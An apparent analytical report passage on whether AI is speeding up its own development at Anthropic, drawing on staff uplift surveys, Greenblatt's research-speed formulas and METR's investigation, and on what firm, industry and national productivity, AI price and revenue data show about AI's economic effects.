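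Public counts also miss software that never reaches a store. A firm can, for example, have an agent build a small internal tool that replaces a paid subscription. In a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, cited by Malo and colleagues, 32 percent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product because it could build what it needed with coding agents. The survey did not measure how much money this saved or how well the in-house tools worked.

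## Whether AI is speeding up the research that improves it

Coding agents may have made Anthropic's researchers two or three times as productive, but AI doesn't improve faster by the same factor, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If engineers can set up three times as many experiments but have no more chips, many of the experiments wait in a queue. In spring 2026 the main sign that AI might be speeding up its own development was one unusually good model, Claude Mythos Preview. By November METR had examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of AI.

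### From faster staff to faster research

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has a rule of thumb for combining staff and compute. He sets it out in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

research speed = (labour uplift)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

Labour uplift here means how many times faster everyone at the company would have to do all their work, including meetings, to be as productive without AI as they are with it. Multiplying the number of staff by the same factor would raise productivity much less. Uplift on new tasks is a different quantity.

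The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles research speed. If compute stays the same, the 2.83x uplift that Kwa derived from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code multiplies research speed by 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. Doubling research speed without more compute takes an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5x.

The exponents are Greenblatt's own judgement, and he trusts the formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold. He also finds exponents of 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, as well as the reverse. The exponents would be hard to measure because AI companies have been increasing labour and compute at the same time.

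Part of AI progress also comes from training models with more compute, which faster researchers don't speed up. Greenblatt puts this part at about a third and better algorithms at two thirds:

overall speed = 2/3 × research speed + 1/3

The table applies both formulas. Its last column uses the middle exponent.

| Labour uplift | Research speed, labour exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 | Overall speed |
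|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55x | 1.14 | 1.27 | 1.36 | 1.18 |
| 2.83x | 1.37 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.51 |
| 4x | 1.52 | 2.14 | 2.64 | 1.76 |
| 5.3x | 1.65 | 2.50 | 3.21 | 2.00 |

The labour exponent affects research speed about as much as the uplift does. Doubling research speed takes a 2.7x uplift if the exponent is 0.7, and a 10x uplift if it is 0.3.

Anthropic's threshold is far higher. In April 2026 it estimated that it would need roughly ten times the uplift it observed to double its overall progress. If the observed uplift was the 4x that its staff reported, the threshold is 40x, which implies a labour exponent of about 0.25 in these formulas. Greenblatt is very sceptical of this. He puts the threshold at 5.3x, and believes that the model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would put it at around 8x.

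Kwa notes that compute is also tripling every year, which by itself multiplies research input by 3^0.45, or about 1.6, each year. But improvements get harder to find, so research input has to keep growing just to maintain the same pace. The speed-up caused by AI is whatever labour uplift adds to the growth from compute.

Some algorithms bring large gains only in large training runs, so researchers who worked faster but had no extra compute could not get the full benefit. Davidson (2026) accepts in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that this weakens the case for a feedback loop that runs on software alone. He guesses that the effect is small, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Compute changes little in that time, so their figures would include little of the gain from scaling up.

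### What Anthropic's staff report

The formula needs a figure for labour uplift, and the most direct figures come from Anthropic's employees. LessWrong user wunan drew attention to their answers for Claude Opus 4.5, and Todd reports their answers for Opus 4.6. The last two rows come from The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, which covers METR's November report.

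| Model | When staff answered | Self-reported uplift | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | by November 2025 | median 2x, mean above 3x | heavy users |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | median 2x, mean 2.5x | researchers |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | 4x | 130 research staff |
| Claude Mythos 5 | mid-2026 | about 6x | informal polls |
| Newest internal model | autumn 2026 | about 12x on average | informal polls and interviews |

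Anthropic reports the 4x figure as a median from its survey of 130 people. Todd describes the Mythos Preview figure as a geometric mean, so he may be referring to a different survey.

In a smaller poll, Anthropic asked 18 researchers whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. One thought it already could, and four more gave it a 50 percent chance after three months' work on its scaffold. Nobody had thought this possible with Opus 4.6. Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall if it discussed the question further with the researchers.

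Greenblatt estimated, with low confidence, that the true uplift from Mythos Preview was about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. His main objection to the 4x figure is that Anthropic did not publish the question behind it or explain what "productivity" meant. Read literally, 4x means that AI helps Anthropic as much as if each employee did four hours' work in every hour. If he believed that, he would cut his forecast for fully automated coding from four years to about 1.3 years. He thinks Anthropic employees who have considered the matter in some detail would also give a figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

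Other evidence supports his doubts. METR's first trial had already shown how far developers can overestimate their gains. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed it.

Median reported uplift doubled between the surveys on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, a pace that Todd calculates would amount to about 16-fold a year. This growth would be accurate if staff always exaggerated by the same factor, but the exaggeration has probably grown too, since task substitution can make reported uplift rise faster than the value of the work.

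### Four explanations of the Mythos Preview jump

Mythos Preview scored about five months ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend, so it was a natural case for testing whether AI had begun to speed up research. Todd considered four explanations for the lead.

The least dramatic explanation would be that Mythos Preview scored above Anthropic's own trend line by chance, or because Anthropic was catching up with its rivals. It was a single model, and Anthropic had previously lagged behind other companies on Epoch AI's index. Analysts outside the company converted the model's score to that index's scale and got about 161, which was on trend for the industry as a whole. A company that was catching up would release a model above its own trend line but not above the industry's.

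Anthropic may also have trained Mythos Preview with an unusually large amount of compute. The model cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large. A company can't increase its training runs that much every few months, so such a jump brings forward some later progress. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some at the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. But a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the Mythos models could still have used more, because Anthropic said only "most".

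Anthropic's models may instead have been learning general skills, such as planning and correcting their own errors. An agent with those skills might go quickly from tasks that take weeks to tasks that take months. One of Todd's readers objects that a junior developer who can finish a feature in several weeks can't necessarily lead a large project for years. Also, if this explanation is right, later models should have kept pulling away from the old trend, but the next releases, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, did not.

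The fourth explanation is that AI had made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd counted the jump as six months of progress in two, or three times the usual pace. Under Greenblatt's formulas, that pace would require a labour uplift of about 12x. But the researchers built Mythos Preview mostly with the help of earlier models, whose uplift they estimated at about 2x. An uplift of 2x makes overall progress about 1.3 times as fast, so AI could explain only a small part of the jump.

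Anthropic reached a similar conclusion. It said the gains it could identify came from human research, and that AI was helping more with engineering than with research judgement. It estimated that the effect of AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace, but did not publish how it made that estimate.

Anthropic also argued that even if AI had caused the jump, earlier models would have been responsible, not Mythos Preview. Greenblatt thinks this reasoning is backwards, because if weaker models had caused a large speed-up, a stronger one should cause a larger one.

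Todd found chance and a large training run the most plausible explanations, which was reasonable in spring 2026. The case for AI-assisted research became much stronger that autumn, when METR saw the scores of unreleased Anthropic models.

### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

METR staff spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They saw scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and staff numbers, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 key employees. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main findings at length. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

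Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). After considering other evidence and its own doubts, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's September system card, which described Mythos Preview as a one-time step. The difference comes mainly from three unreleased models, whose training ended between July and October. As thezvi points out, the public models alone could fit a single step followed by a return to the old pace, but the series that includes the internal models does not. Anthropic's estimates of the speed-up also rose, according to thezvi, from 1.5x or more in the system card for Opus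 5.5 to about 1.7x in a later card for a Haiku model.

METR attributed most of the speed-up in October 2026 to AI. It was confident that Anthropic had not been increasing its training compute any faster than before, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. Interviews and surveys were also consistent with AI having caused a doubling. But METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the faster trend began.

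Greenblatt's formulas give a rough check on the staff's latest answers. They imply a labour uplift of about 4.7x if AI caused the whole rise to 1.9 times the old pace, or about 2.6x if it caused half the rise. An uplift of 12x would make progress almost three times as fast, which is at the top of the range METR considered plausible. Staff are therefore probably still overestimating their gains, but the uplift has grown well beyond the 1.55x that Greenblatt estimated in spring. He had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x during 2026, according to thezvi.

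METR gives several reasons its figure could be wrong, and uncutnews.ch reprints them in German in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. The index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, and METR may have given too little weight to human contributions. On the other hand, some growth rates seemed to have risen further in recent months, and the index sometimes grew more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

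Outsiders can't check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's team also disagreed about how to interpret what they had seen. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to tell by how much. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

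KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with internal data and concluded that the risk report had understated the acceleration.

### Kaplan's and OpenAI's accounts

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December by Anthropic's chief science officer, charts how the company's models have improved since 2023. Kaplan says that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in capability. His charts show each model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text after the first stage of training. A second stage, reinforcement learning, teaches the model to solve problems and write code but does not change this loss.

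Models with almost the same loss can differ widely in ability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives figures from the charts, with capability on Anthropic's index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 while the loss hardly changed, so nearly all of that gain came after pretraining. GPT-4.5 scored much lower than o3 despite having a much better loss.

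Kaplan's account makes a feedback loop more plausible, because AI can help invent algorithms much sooner than it can build data centres. If algorithms produce 90 percent of progress, a 4x labour uplift raises overall speed to 2.03x, compared with 1.76x under Greenblatt's two-thirds share. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which supports using a lower labour exponent. With an exponent of 0.3 and the same 90 percent share, the uplift raises overall speed to only 1.46x.

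His account also doesn't show whether people or AI did the work, since people invented better algorithms long before AI could help. McCandlish expects AI to take over more algorithmic research, and he argues in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that this could speed up progress further, even if training runs grow little.

OpenAI credits AI with less of its progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, shows that the loss of the company's models fell steeply in 2026. He attributes the fall mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and less to automation. But he reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models, and he thinks a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as early as 2027.

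That need not contradict METR, which studied a different company and used a measure that includes reinforcement learning. OpenAI's curve is also uncertain. The loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this shape comes from how OpenAI measured the loss, and that OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of test data.

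### Telling a feedback loop from a one-off jump

In a feedback loop, the pace of improvement keeps rising. Suppose a capability index used to rise by 7 points every half-year. The table shows how far ahead of that trend the best model would be in three invented cases. In the last case, the pace over successive half-years is 1.3, 1.7, 2.2 and 2.9 times the old pace.

| After half-year | One-off jump | Pace doubles once | Feedback loop |
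|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 14 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 21 | 15 |
| 4 | 6 | 28 | 29 |

A one-off jump is soon easy to identify, but a loop is harder to distinguish from a pace that doubles and stays there. After two years their leads are almost equal and differ only in how fast they are growing. In the last half-year, the lead grew by about 13 points with the loop and by 7 with the doubled pace. METR's ratio of 1.9 is an average over one year, so it is evidence against a single jump but can't be used to distinguish a loop from a lasting doubling.

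Evidence from more recent models could help. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three unreleased models in Kaplan's charts, dated August, September and November, with the November model well above Claude Fable 5.2. But these may be the same three models that METR saw, in which case they add little new evidence.

In a feedback loop, labour uplift rises first, and model progress speeds up some months later, when models built with the better tools are ready. AI's share of the gains should also grow with each generation, while training compute and staff numbers grow no faster than before. METR's findings fit part of this pattern. Training compute grew no faster than before, and METR thinks AI contributed more to the acceleration in October 2026 than a year earlier.

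The loop would also have to overcome diminishing returns. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within twelve months, but it had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more data. So far, AI has helped mainly as an assistant to human researchers, which limits its effect to what they can direct and check. METR saw some signs that AI systems would soon contribute more on their own, which would remove that limit, but the research would still need compute.

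## What firm, industry and national figures can show

To measure AI's effects across the economy, economists rely on business surveys, industry accounts and national statistics, which cover far more work than any trial or company study. But these sources combine the effects of better models, wider use and more skilled use, and a gain may take years to appear in them. Through autumn 2026, they show some signs that AI use is benefiting particular industries, but no clear acceleration in the economy as a whole.

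### From one worker's gain to national growth

Suppose AI raises programmers' output by 40 percent, and programmers make up 20 of a company's 100 employees. The company could now produce the same software with 14.3 programmers, freeing 5.7 people and raising its productivity by about 6 percent. If companies like this one account for a tenth of the economy and the rest gain nothing, national productivity rises by 0.6 percent. Over three years, that is 0.2 percentage points a year.

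Even a big improvement in the models would be hard to see in national productivity figures. If the programmers' gain doubled from 40 to 80 percent, the company's gain would rise from 6 to about 10 percent, and the national gain from 0.6 to about 1 percent. Recessions, trade disputes and changes in who is working can easily move national productivity by more than that increase.

The example assumes that the freed employees do something equally useful. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warn in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, that a 10 percent improvement on one task may bring a firm a much smaller gain because of adjustment costs or bottlenecks elsewhere. Code review was such a bottleneck in the single-firm study of developers. Output statistics also miss some gains. Statisticians often infer the output of service firms from revenue, so if an accountancy firm passes its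 savings on to clients as lower fees, its measured output may be too low.

### How many people and firms use AI

Estimates of AI use in America around the end of 2025 ranged from 6 to 78 percent, depending on what researchers counted. The table draws on *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026), *AI ökar tempot* (Realtid), *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) and *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (NBER, 2026).

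| Share in the United States | Date | Percent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who used AI | August 2025 | 55 | Wells |
| Workers who used generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41 | Realtid |
| Work hours in which workers used it | November 2025 | just under 6 | Realtid |
| Firms that used AI, Census Bureau survey | end of 2025 | 18 | Allen |
| Firms that used AI, survey of executives | November 2025 to January 2026 | 78 | NBER |

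The two figures for firms are from almost the same date. Differences in question wording and in the mix of firms probably explain much of the gap between them. The Census Bureau asks whether a business has used AI in the past two weeks, and most American businesses are small. The executives' survey counted any current use, and larger firms were more likely to report using AI. By December 2026, the Census Bureau's figure had reached about a quarter.

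A change of survey can also create a false trend. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) takes its 2022 and 2023 figures for the share of American companies using AI from different Census surveys, which asked different questions. The share was 5.2 percent in 2022 and 4.4 percent in 2023, so AI use appears to fall in the year after ChatGPT came out. In the 2022 data, almost a quarter of companies did not know whether they used AI.

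The share of work hours spent using AI matters most for productivity. If 41 percent of workers used AI, and their use made up 6 percent of all work hours, the average user used it for about one hour in seven. Heavier use by the same people could raise national output a good deal, even if the number of users stayed the same.

### The productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Highfill and Samuels recount that economists took about 13 years to agree that computers had contributed a lot to growth. Part of the delay arose because the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles America's national accounts, did not count software as an investment until 1999.

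The J-curve that Imas describes is one explanation for such delays. Chad Syverson, a University of Chicago economist who helped develop the idea, sets out the accounting in an August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. Reorganising a firm around AI is an investment, like building an office, but standard accounts record only its cost, so measured productivity is too low at first. Later, the new organisation helps produce more output, but the accounts don't count it as an input, so measured productivity is too high.

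The table shows an imaginary company with 100 employees, who at first each produce one unit a year. For three years, some of them reorganise the work around AI while the others gradually produce more. The last two columns count each year an employee spends reorganising as one unit of output.

| Year | Employees reorganising | Output per other employee | Measured output | Growth | Output with investment counted | Growth |
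|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 | | 100 | |
| 2 | 5 | 1.00 | 95 | −5.0% | 100 | 0.0% |
| 3 | 5 | 1.02 | 96.9 | 2.0% | 101.9 | 1.9% |
| 4 | 2 | 1.06 | 103.9 | 7.2% | 105.9 | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0 | 1.10 | 110 | 5.9% | 110 | 3.9% |

Measured growth rises from −5 to 7 percent in two years, about three times the change in the more complete measure. This could happen even if the company used the same model throughout. Economists would therefore expect a sudden rise in productivity after a slow start from an ordinary technology once its users have finished reorganising, even if AI isn't accelerating.

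For earlier technologies, Syverson and his co-authors found that the early understatement could last well over a decade and add up to more than 10 percent of productivity. With a delay that long, the theory could explain away almost any disappointing figure, so it needs support from data on individual firms.

### The dip in American factories

The most detailed firm data come from manufacturing. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) draws on two surveys, conducted with the Census Bureau, that asked factory managers about technologies such as machine vision and AI-based maintenance. The surveys cover 2017 and 2021, so they include no generative AI like ChatGPT. By 2021 about 23 percent of plants used some form of AI.

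McElheran and colleagues measured each plant's total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to labour, equipment and materials combined, and built an index of how much AI it used. Plants one standard deviation higher on the index had 1.33 percent lower TFP than otherwise similar plants. The true effect may be worse, because well-run companies tend to adopt technology first, which should make AI users look more productive.

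To deal with that problem, McElheran and colleagues compared plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle with plants whose managers did not. The obstacle affects AI use but, they argue, has no other effect on output. They estimate the loss at about 44 percent with this method. That estimate applies only to plants whose AI use depended on having the expertise, and the researchers do not consider it typical. Plants without the obstacle also used only about 8 percent more AI, so a small unrelated difference between the two groups could produce a large error in the estimate.

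The losses were partly real and partly an accounting effect. Plants that used more AI held more unfinished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut staff. Older plants lost the most, and about half of their loss was associated with dropping management practices that had worked well before, such as regular reviews of production targets.

The early adopters that survived went on to grow faster. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2 percent more labour productivity growth between 2017 and 2021. Across plants of all ages, it was associated with 0.8 percent employment growth, while employment in the whole sector fell by 1.5 percent. These figures overstate the recovery because they leave out firms that AI may have helped put out of business. McElheran and colleagues could not determine when the gains overtook the losses.

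Generative AI may follow a shallower curve, since a firm can subscribe to a chatbot without rebuilding a production line. But coding agents may be closer to the factory case because they put pressure on the whole process of reviewing and releasing software.

### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. According to NBER, 69 percent of firms in the four countries used AI, but 89 percent reported no effect on labour productivity over the past three years. The average gain across all firms was 0.29 percent. The executives used AI for about an hour and a half a week.

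Executives expected a gain of 1.4 percent over the next three years, almost five times as much. Only about 75 percent expected to be using AI by then, so they must have expected most of the increase to come from heavier use, better use or better models rather than from new adopters. Their forecasts deserve caution, because American executives predicted a gain of 2.3 percent while American employees predicted 0.9 percent.

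A separate survey of 734 finance executives found somewhat larger gains. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked how AI had changed revenue and employment. The answers implied that AI raised revenue per employee by about 0.6 percent in 2025. The implied gains for 2026 were 1.6 percent at small firms and 2.4 percent at large ones. Revenue per employee isn't a pure measure of output, because it can also rise when a firm charges more.

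When Baslandze and colleagues asked executives directly about output per worker, they reported larger gains than their answers on revenue and employment implied. The researchers think the extra revenue may come later, or that quality has improved in ways customers are not yet paying for. The executives may also have overestimated the gains, given how badly the developers in METR's first trial misjudged their own speed. Most firms had invested little in AI. The median large firm planned to spend $258 per employee in 2026, and more than half of AI spending went on subscriptions, services and training.

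### Did industries that use more AI speed up?

If AI raises productivity, industries that use it heavily should have improved more than the rest. Syverson tested this with American data. For each sector, he compared the change in its contribution to national productivity growth between 2007–19 and 2019–25 with the share of its firms that used AI in 2025, giving large employers more weight.

Sectors that used more AI improved more, but the link was too weak to rule out chance. Retail was the main exception, with low AI use and a large productivity gain. Without retail, the link is more than twice as strong and much less likely to be due to chance. Syverson warns against relying on that result, since dropping a sector that doesn't fit after seeing the results makes almost any pattern look stronger. His later period also starts three years before ChatGPT, so it includes the pandemic and its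 aftermath.

Highfill and Samuels found a stronger result in the national accounts. After 2021, TFP grew about 2.1 points a year faster than expected in the quarter of sectors that used AI most, compared with other industries. That seems too large to come from AI use. Only about 5 percent of all companies used AI in 2022, and a sector needed just over 7 percent to be in the top quarter. If AI users produced a tenth of such a sector's output, their TFP would have had to grow 21 points a year faster than it would have without AI to explain the result.

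The result also depends on when the researchers measured AI use. When they select the sectors that used AI most in 2018, the estimate falls to 0.9 points and is compatible with no effect. The data end in 2023. The method also doesn't separate industries that use AI from those that make it, so a boom among software producers could look like a benefit to their customers.

Keynes, in *Where is AI showing up in the productivity data?*, describes two ways economists at the St. Louis Fed tried to improve the test. They replaced adoption rates with workers' own estimates of how much time AI saved them. They also compared each industry's productivity growth since ChatGPT's release with its trend from 2015 to 2019, which removes differences that already existed. Productivity growth had sped up more in industries where workers reported saving more time, such as information services and professional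 services. The link became slightly stronger when the data were extended from the second quarter of 2025 to the third.

Self-reported time savings are uncertain, and Keynes notes that workers may not spend the saved time on anything productive. More innovative industries may also have adopted AI early and seen faster productivity growth for other reasons. Soto and colleagues sorted industries into three groups by how exposed their work is to AI, and found that productivity grew faster in the highly exposed industries. But the trends in all three groups had stayed fairly steady, which supports an AI effect less strongly than a recent change would.

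### Why these comparisons can't detect better models

Even if the St. Louis Fed's result were entirely due to AI, it would show that using AI is beneficial but not whether models were improving, let alone improving faster.

Suppose two industries have adoption rates of 10 and 40 percent, and the uplift is 1.05 for everyone who uses AI. By the output formula, AI raises output by 0.5 percent in the first and 2 percent in the second, a gap of 1.5 percentage points. The gap doubles to 3 points if better models raise the uplift to 1.10, or if the models stay the same and adoption rises to 20 and 80 percent.

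Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a widening gap between industries as an early sign of AI-driven productivity. Such a gap would be useful evidence of AI's economic effect, but we would expect it whether models improve or people use them more widely and skilfully. Dividing the gap by the difference in adoption helps separate wider adoption from greater uplift per user. In the example, the result is 5 percent per user when only adoption rises and 10 percent when uplift rises. But practice, heavier use and reorganisation would also raise that figure, and an economist can't hold the model constant because every industry can buy the same new models in the same month.

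### The dispute over national productivity

American labour productivity, or output per hour worked, has grown faster since 2022 than in the decade before the pandemic. The first three rows come from Syverson, and the last from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' November 2026 release.

| Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1995 to 2004 | nearly 3.0% |
| 2010s | about 1.5% |
| Since mid-2022 | about 2.2% |
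| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Another 0.7 points a year would make income per person about 7 percent higher after a decade. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist and one of Syverson's co-authors on the J-curve, thinks AI is already contributing. In a February article titled "The AI productivity take-off is finally visible", he pointed to a revision that cut the official estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 (Fortune, 2026). Fewer workers had produced the year's output than previously estimated, so output per worker must have been higher.

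The revision removed 403,000 jobs, only about a quarter of a percent of American employment, so it raises estimated productivity growth for 2025 by about a quarter of a percentage point. Mint puts productivity growth that year at about 1.9 percent, close to the long-run average. It also reports that output has outgrown employment by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of the years since 1950, so a gap of that size is not unusual.

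Critics of Brynjolfsson's reading also point to data centres. Building and equipping them adds to GDP whether or not AI helps anyone work faster. The Harvard economist Jason Furman attributed about 90 percent of growth in the first half of 2025 to this kind of investment. That overstates its net contribution, because much of the equipment is imported and he did not subtract imports. Soto and colleagues subtracted them and found that the net contribution varied a lot from quarter to quarter. Research at the San Francisco Fed, which Mint also cites, found underlying productivity gains close to zero after excluding the effect of investment.

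The workforce also changed. Stricter immigration policy reduced the number of workers in farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low, and firms employed fewer temporary staff. Such changes raise average output per worker even if nobody works better. If 90 workers produce 100 units each and 10 produce 50, the average is 95. If two of the less productive workers leave, it rises about 1 percent, to 95.9. Keynes adds that uncertainty about tariffs may have made American companies hesitate to hire.

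The timing also weakens the AI explanation. Productivity growth picked up in mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released and while AI investment was still small. Syverson notes that people were changing jobs and starting businesses more often at the time, which may have started the improvement. AI could have contributed since then, and he thinks this becomes more plausible the longer the pickup lasts.

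Federal Reserve staff reached a similar view in November 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI's effect on national productivity growth is small so far, and that the recent improvement probably has causes that predate generative AI. They completed most of the analysis in June. They expect large and lasting effects in future, so they disagree with Brynjolfsson mainly about when those effects begin.

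Workers' reports of time saved give a rough idea of how much AI could have added to growth. In the FRED Blog's figures, the share of work hours saved rose from 1.6 to 2.2 percent in seven quarters, about 0.35 points a year. If workers used all of that time productively, AI would explain about half of the difference between growth of 1.5 and 2.2 percent. It probably explains less, although the survey leaves out work that people do only because AI made it possible.

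The trend over several years matters more to the question of acceleration than the argument about 2025. Growth in the latest year was about the same as the average since 2022. The national figures through the third quarter of 2026 show no sign of a rising contribution from AI, though weaker growth elsewhere could be hiding one.

### A price for AI output

Researchers can use prices to study progress in AI before its customers' productivity changes. *Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary NBER conference paper by Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), divides the economy into a sector that produces AI and one that uses it. If productivity grows faster in the producing sector, AI becomes cheaper relative to other goods. Over the long run, its relative price should fall at a rate about equal to the difference in total factor productivity (TFP) growth between the two sectors.

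The spread of AI needs a separate measure, and the paper proposes the share of each industry's income that goes to AI software, data and computing. Spread can move very differently from the price of AI, which may fall quickly for years while users gain little, because they have not yet reorganised or because the tasks AI speeds up are not the ones limiting their output.

Current accounting rules make the second measure hard to use. When a firm buys a machine, statisticians record an investment and count it as part of the firm's capital. When the firm pays for AI through the cloud, they usually record a running cost, like electricity. Bontadini and colleagues argue that such payments are rent for capital that someone else owns. Recording them as running costs makes the industries that use AI look less dependent on it and the returns look more concentrated among AI companies.

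To measure price, they took 21 models released between March 2023 and March 2026 and averaged each model's prices per million input and output tokens. GPT-4's average was $45 at launch. A trend fitted to 19 of the models fell by 24.5 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 46 percent to a rise of 6 percent. The trend is very uncertain because companies alternate between cheap and expensive releases.

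A token from a better model is worth more, so the researchers also adjusted for quality using the ECI:

adjusted price = token price × (GPT-4's ECI / the model's ECI)

In the draft, the adjusted price falls by 38.5 percent a year (interval 14 to 56 percent), from $45 to about $8. These figures do not seem to follow from the formula. GPT-4's score is about 126, and the trend in the best scores had reached roughly 159 by March 2026, so the index grew by about 8 percent a year. Dividing the token price by this index changes its annual fall from 24.5 percent to about 30 percent, and its final value from $21 to about $17.

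A deeper problem with dividing by the ECI is that the index has no true zero. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, GPT-4 would score 26 and the best model 59, and the same formula would give a price of about $9. The calculated rate at which quality-adjusted AI gets cheaper therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of zero point.

The cost of completing a fixed task would be a better basis than the price per token. Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens and needs 200,000 tokens for a job, while a new one costs $20 per million and needs 50,000. The price per token has doubled, but the job now costs $1 instead of $2. Soto and colleagues decided against publishing a token price series partly for this reason and partly because large customers often pay less than the listed price. Some companies already charge by the job. The software firm Salesforce charges a fixed rate for each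 conversation its agents complete. Bontadini and colleagues consider this a promising unit if statisticians can also allow for how many tasks the agents complete without help.

Even an ideal price index would not measure capability alone. AI can become cheaper because models are more efficient, chips are cheaper or companies accept lower profits. A price war would therefore look like faster progress in the index, and a chip shortage like slower progress. The researchers left one model, DeepSeek R1, out of their trend because they saw its very low price as an attempt to enter the market.

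### What AI companies' revenue combines

Revenue has an advantage over surveys, because customers have to pay for what they say they value. Todd calls it his favourite benchmark for this reason. But it is the product of three things:

revenue = number of users × use per user × price

Each of the imaginary companies below multiplies its revenue by 4.5 in a year.

| Main cause | Users | Tokens per user | Price per token | Revenue |
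|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider use | 4x | 1.5x | 0.75x | 4.5x |
| Heavier use | 1.5x | 4x | 0.75x | 4.5x |
| Higher prices | 2x | 1.5x | 1.5x | 4.5x |

Better models could raise revenue in every row, by attracting customers, giving them more uses for AI or letting the company charge more. Good marketing, users' growing practice or a shortage of computing power could also raise it. Many customers pay a flat monthly fee, so their use can grow a lot, up to a limit, without adding to revenue.

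Todd's revenue total, which leaves out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual pace of 8-fold in early 2026. Anthropic's rising share of the total explains much of this speed-up. If OpenAI's revenue grows 3.5-fold a year and Anthropic's grows 10-fold, the total grows about 4.2-fold when Anthropic has a tenth of the revenue and 6.8-fold when it has half.

Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026, an exceptional pace that would multiply it 81-fold if sustained for a year. Todd doubted that this could last because there was not enough computing power to serve so many new customers. If Anthropic's growth falls to OpenAI's rate once it has less market share left to win, growth in the two companies' combined revenue will slow to that rate too.

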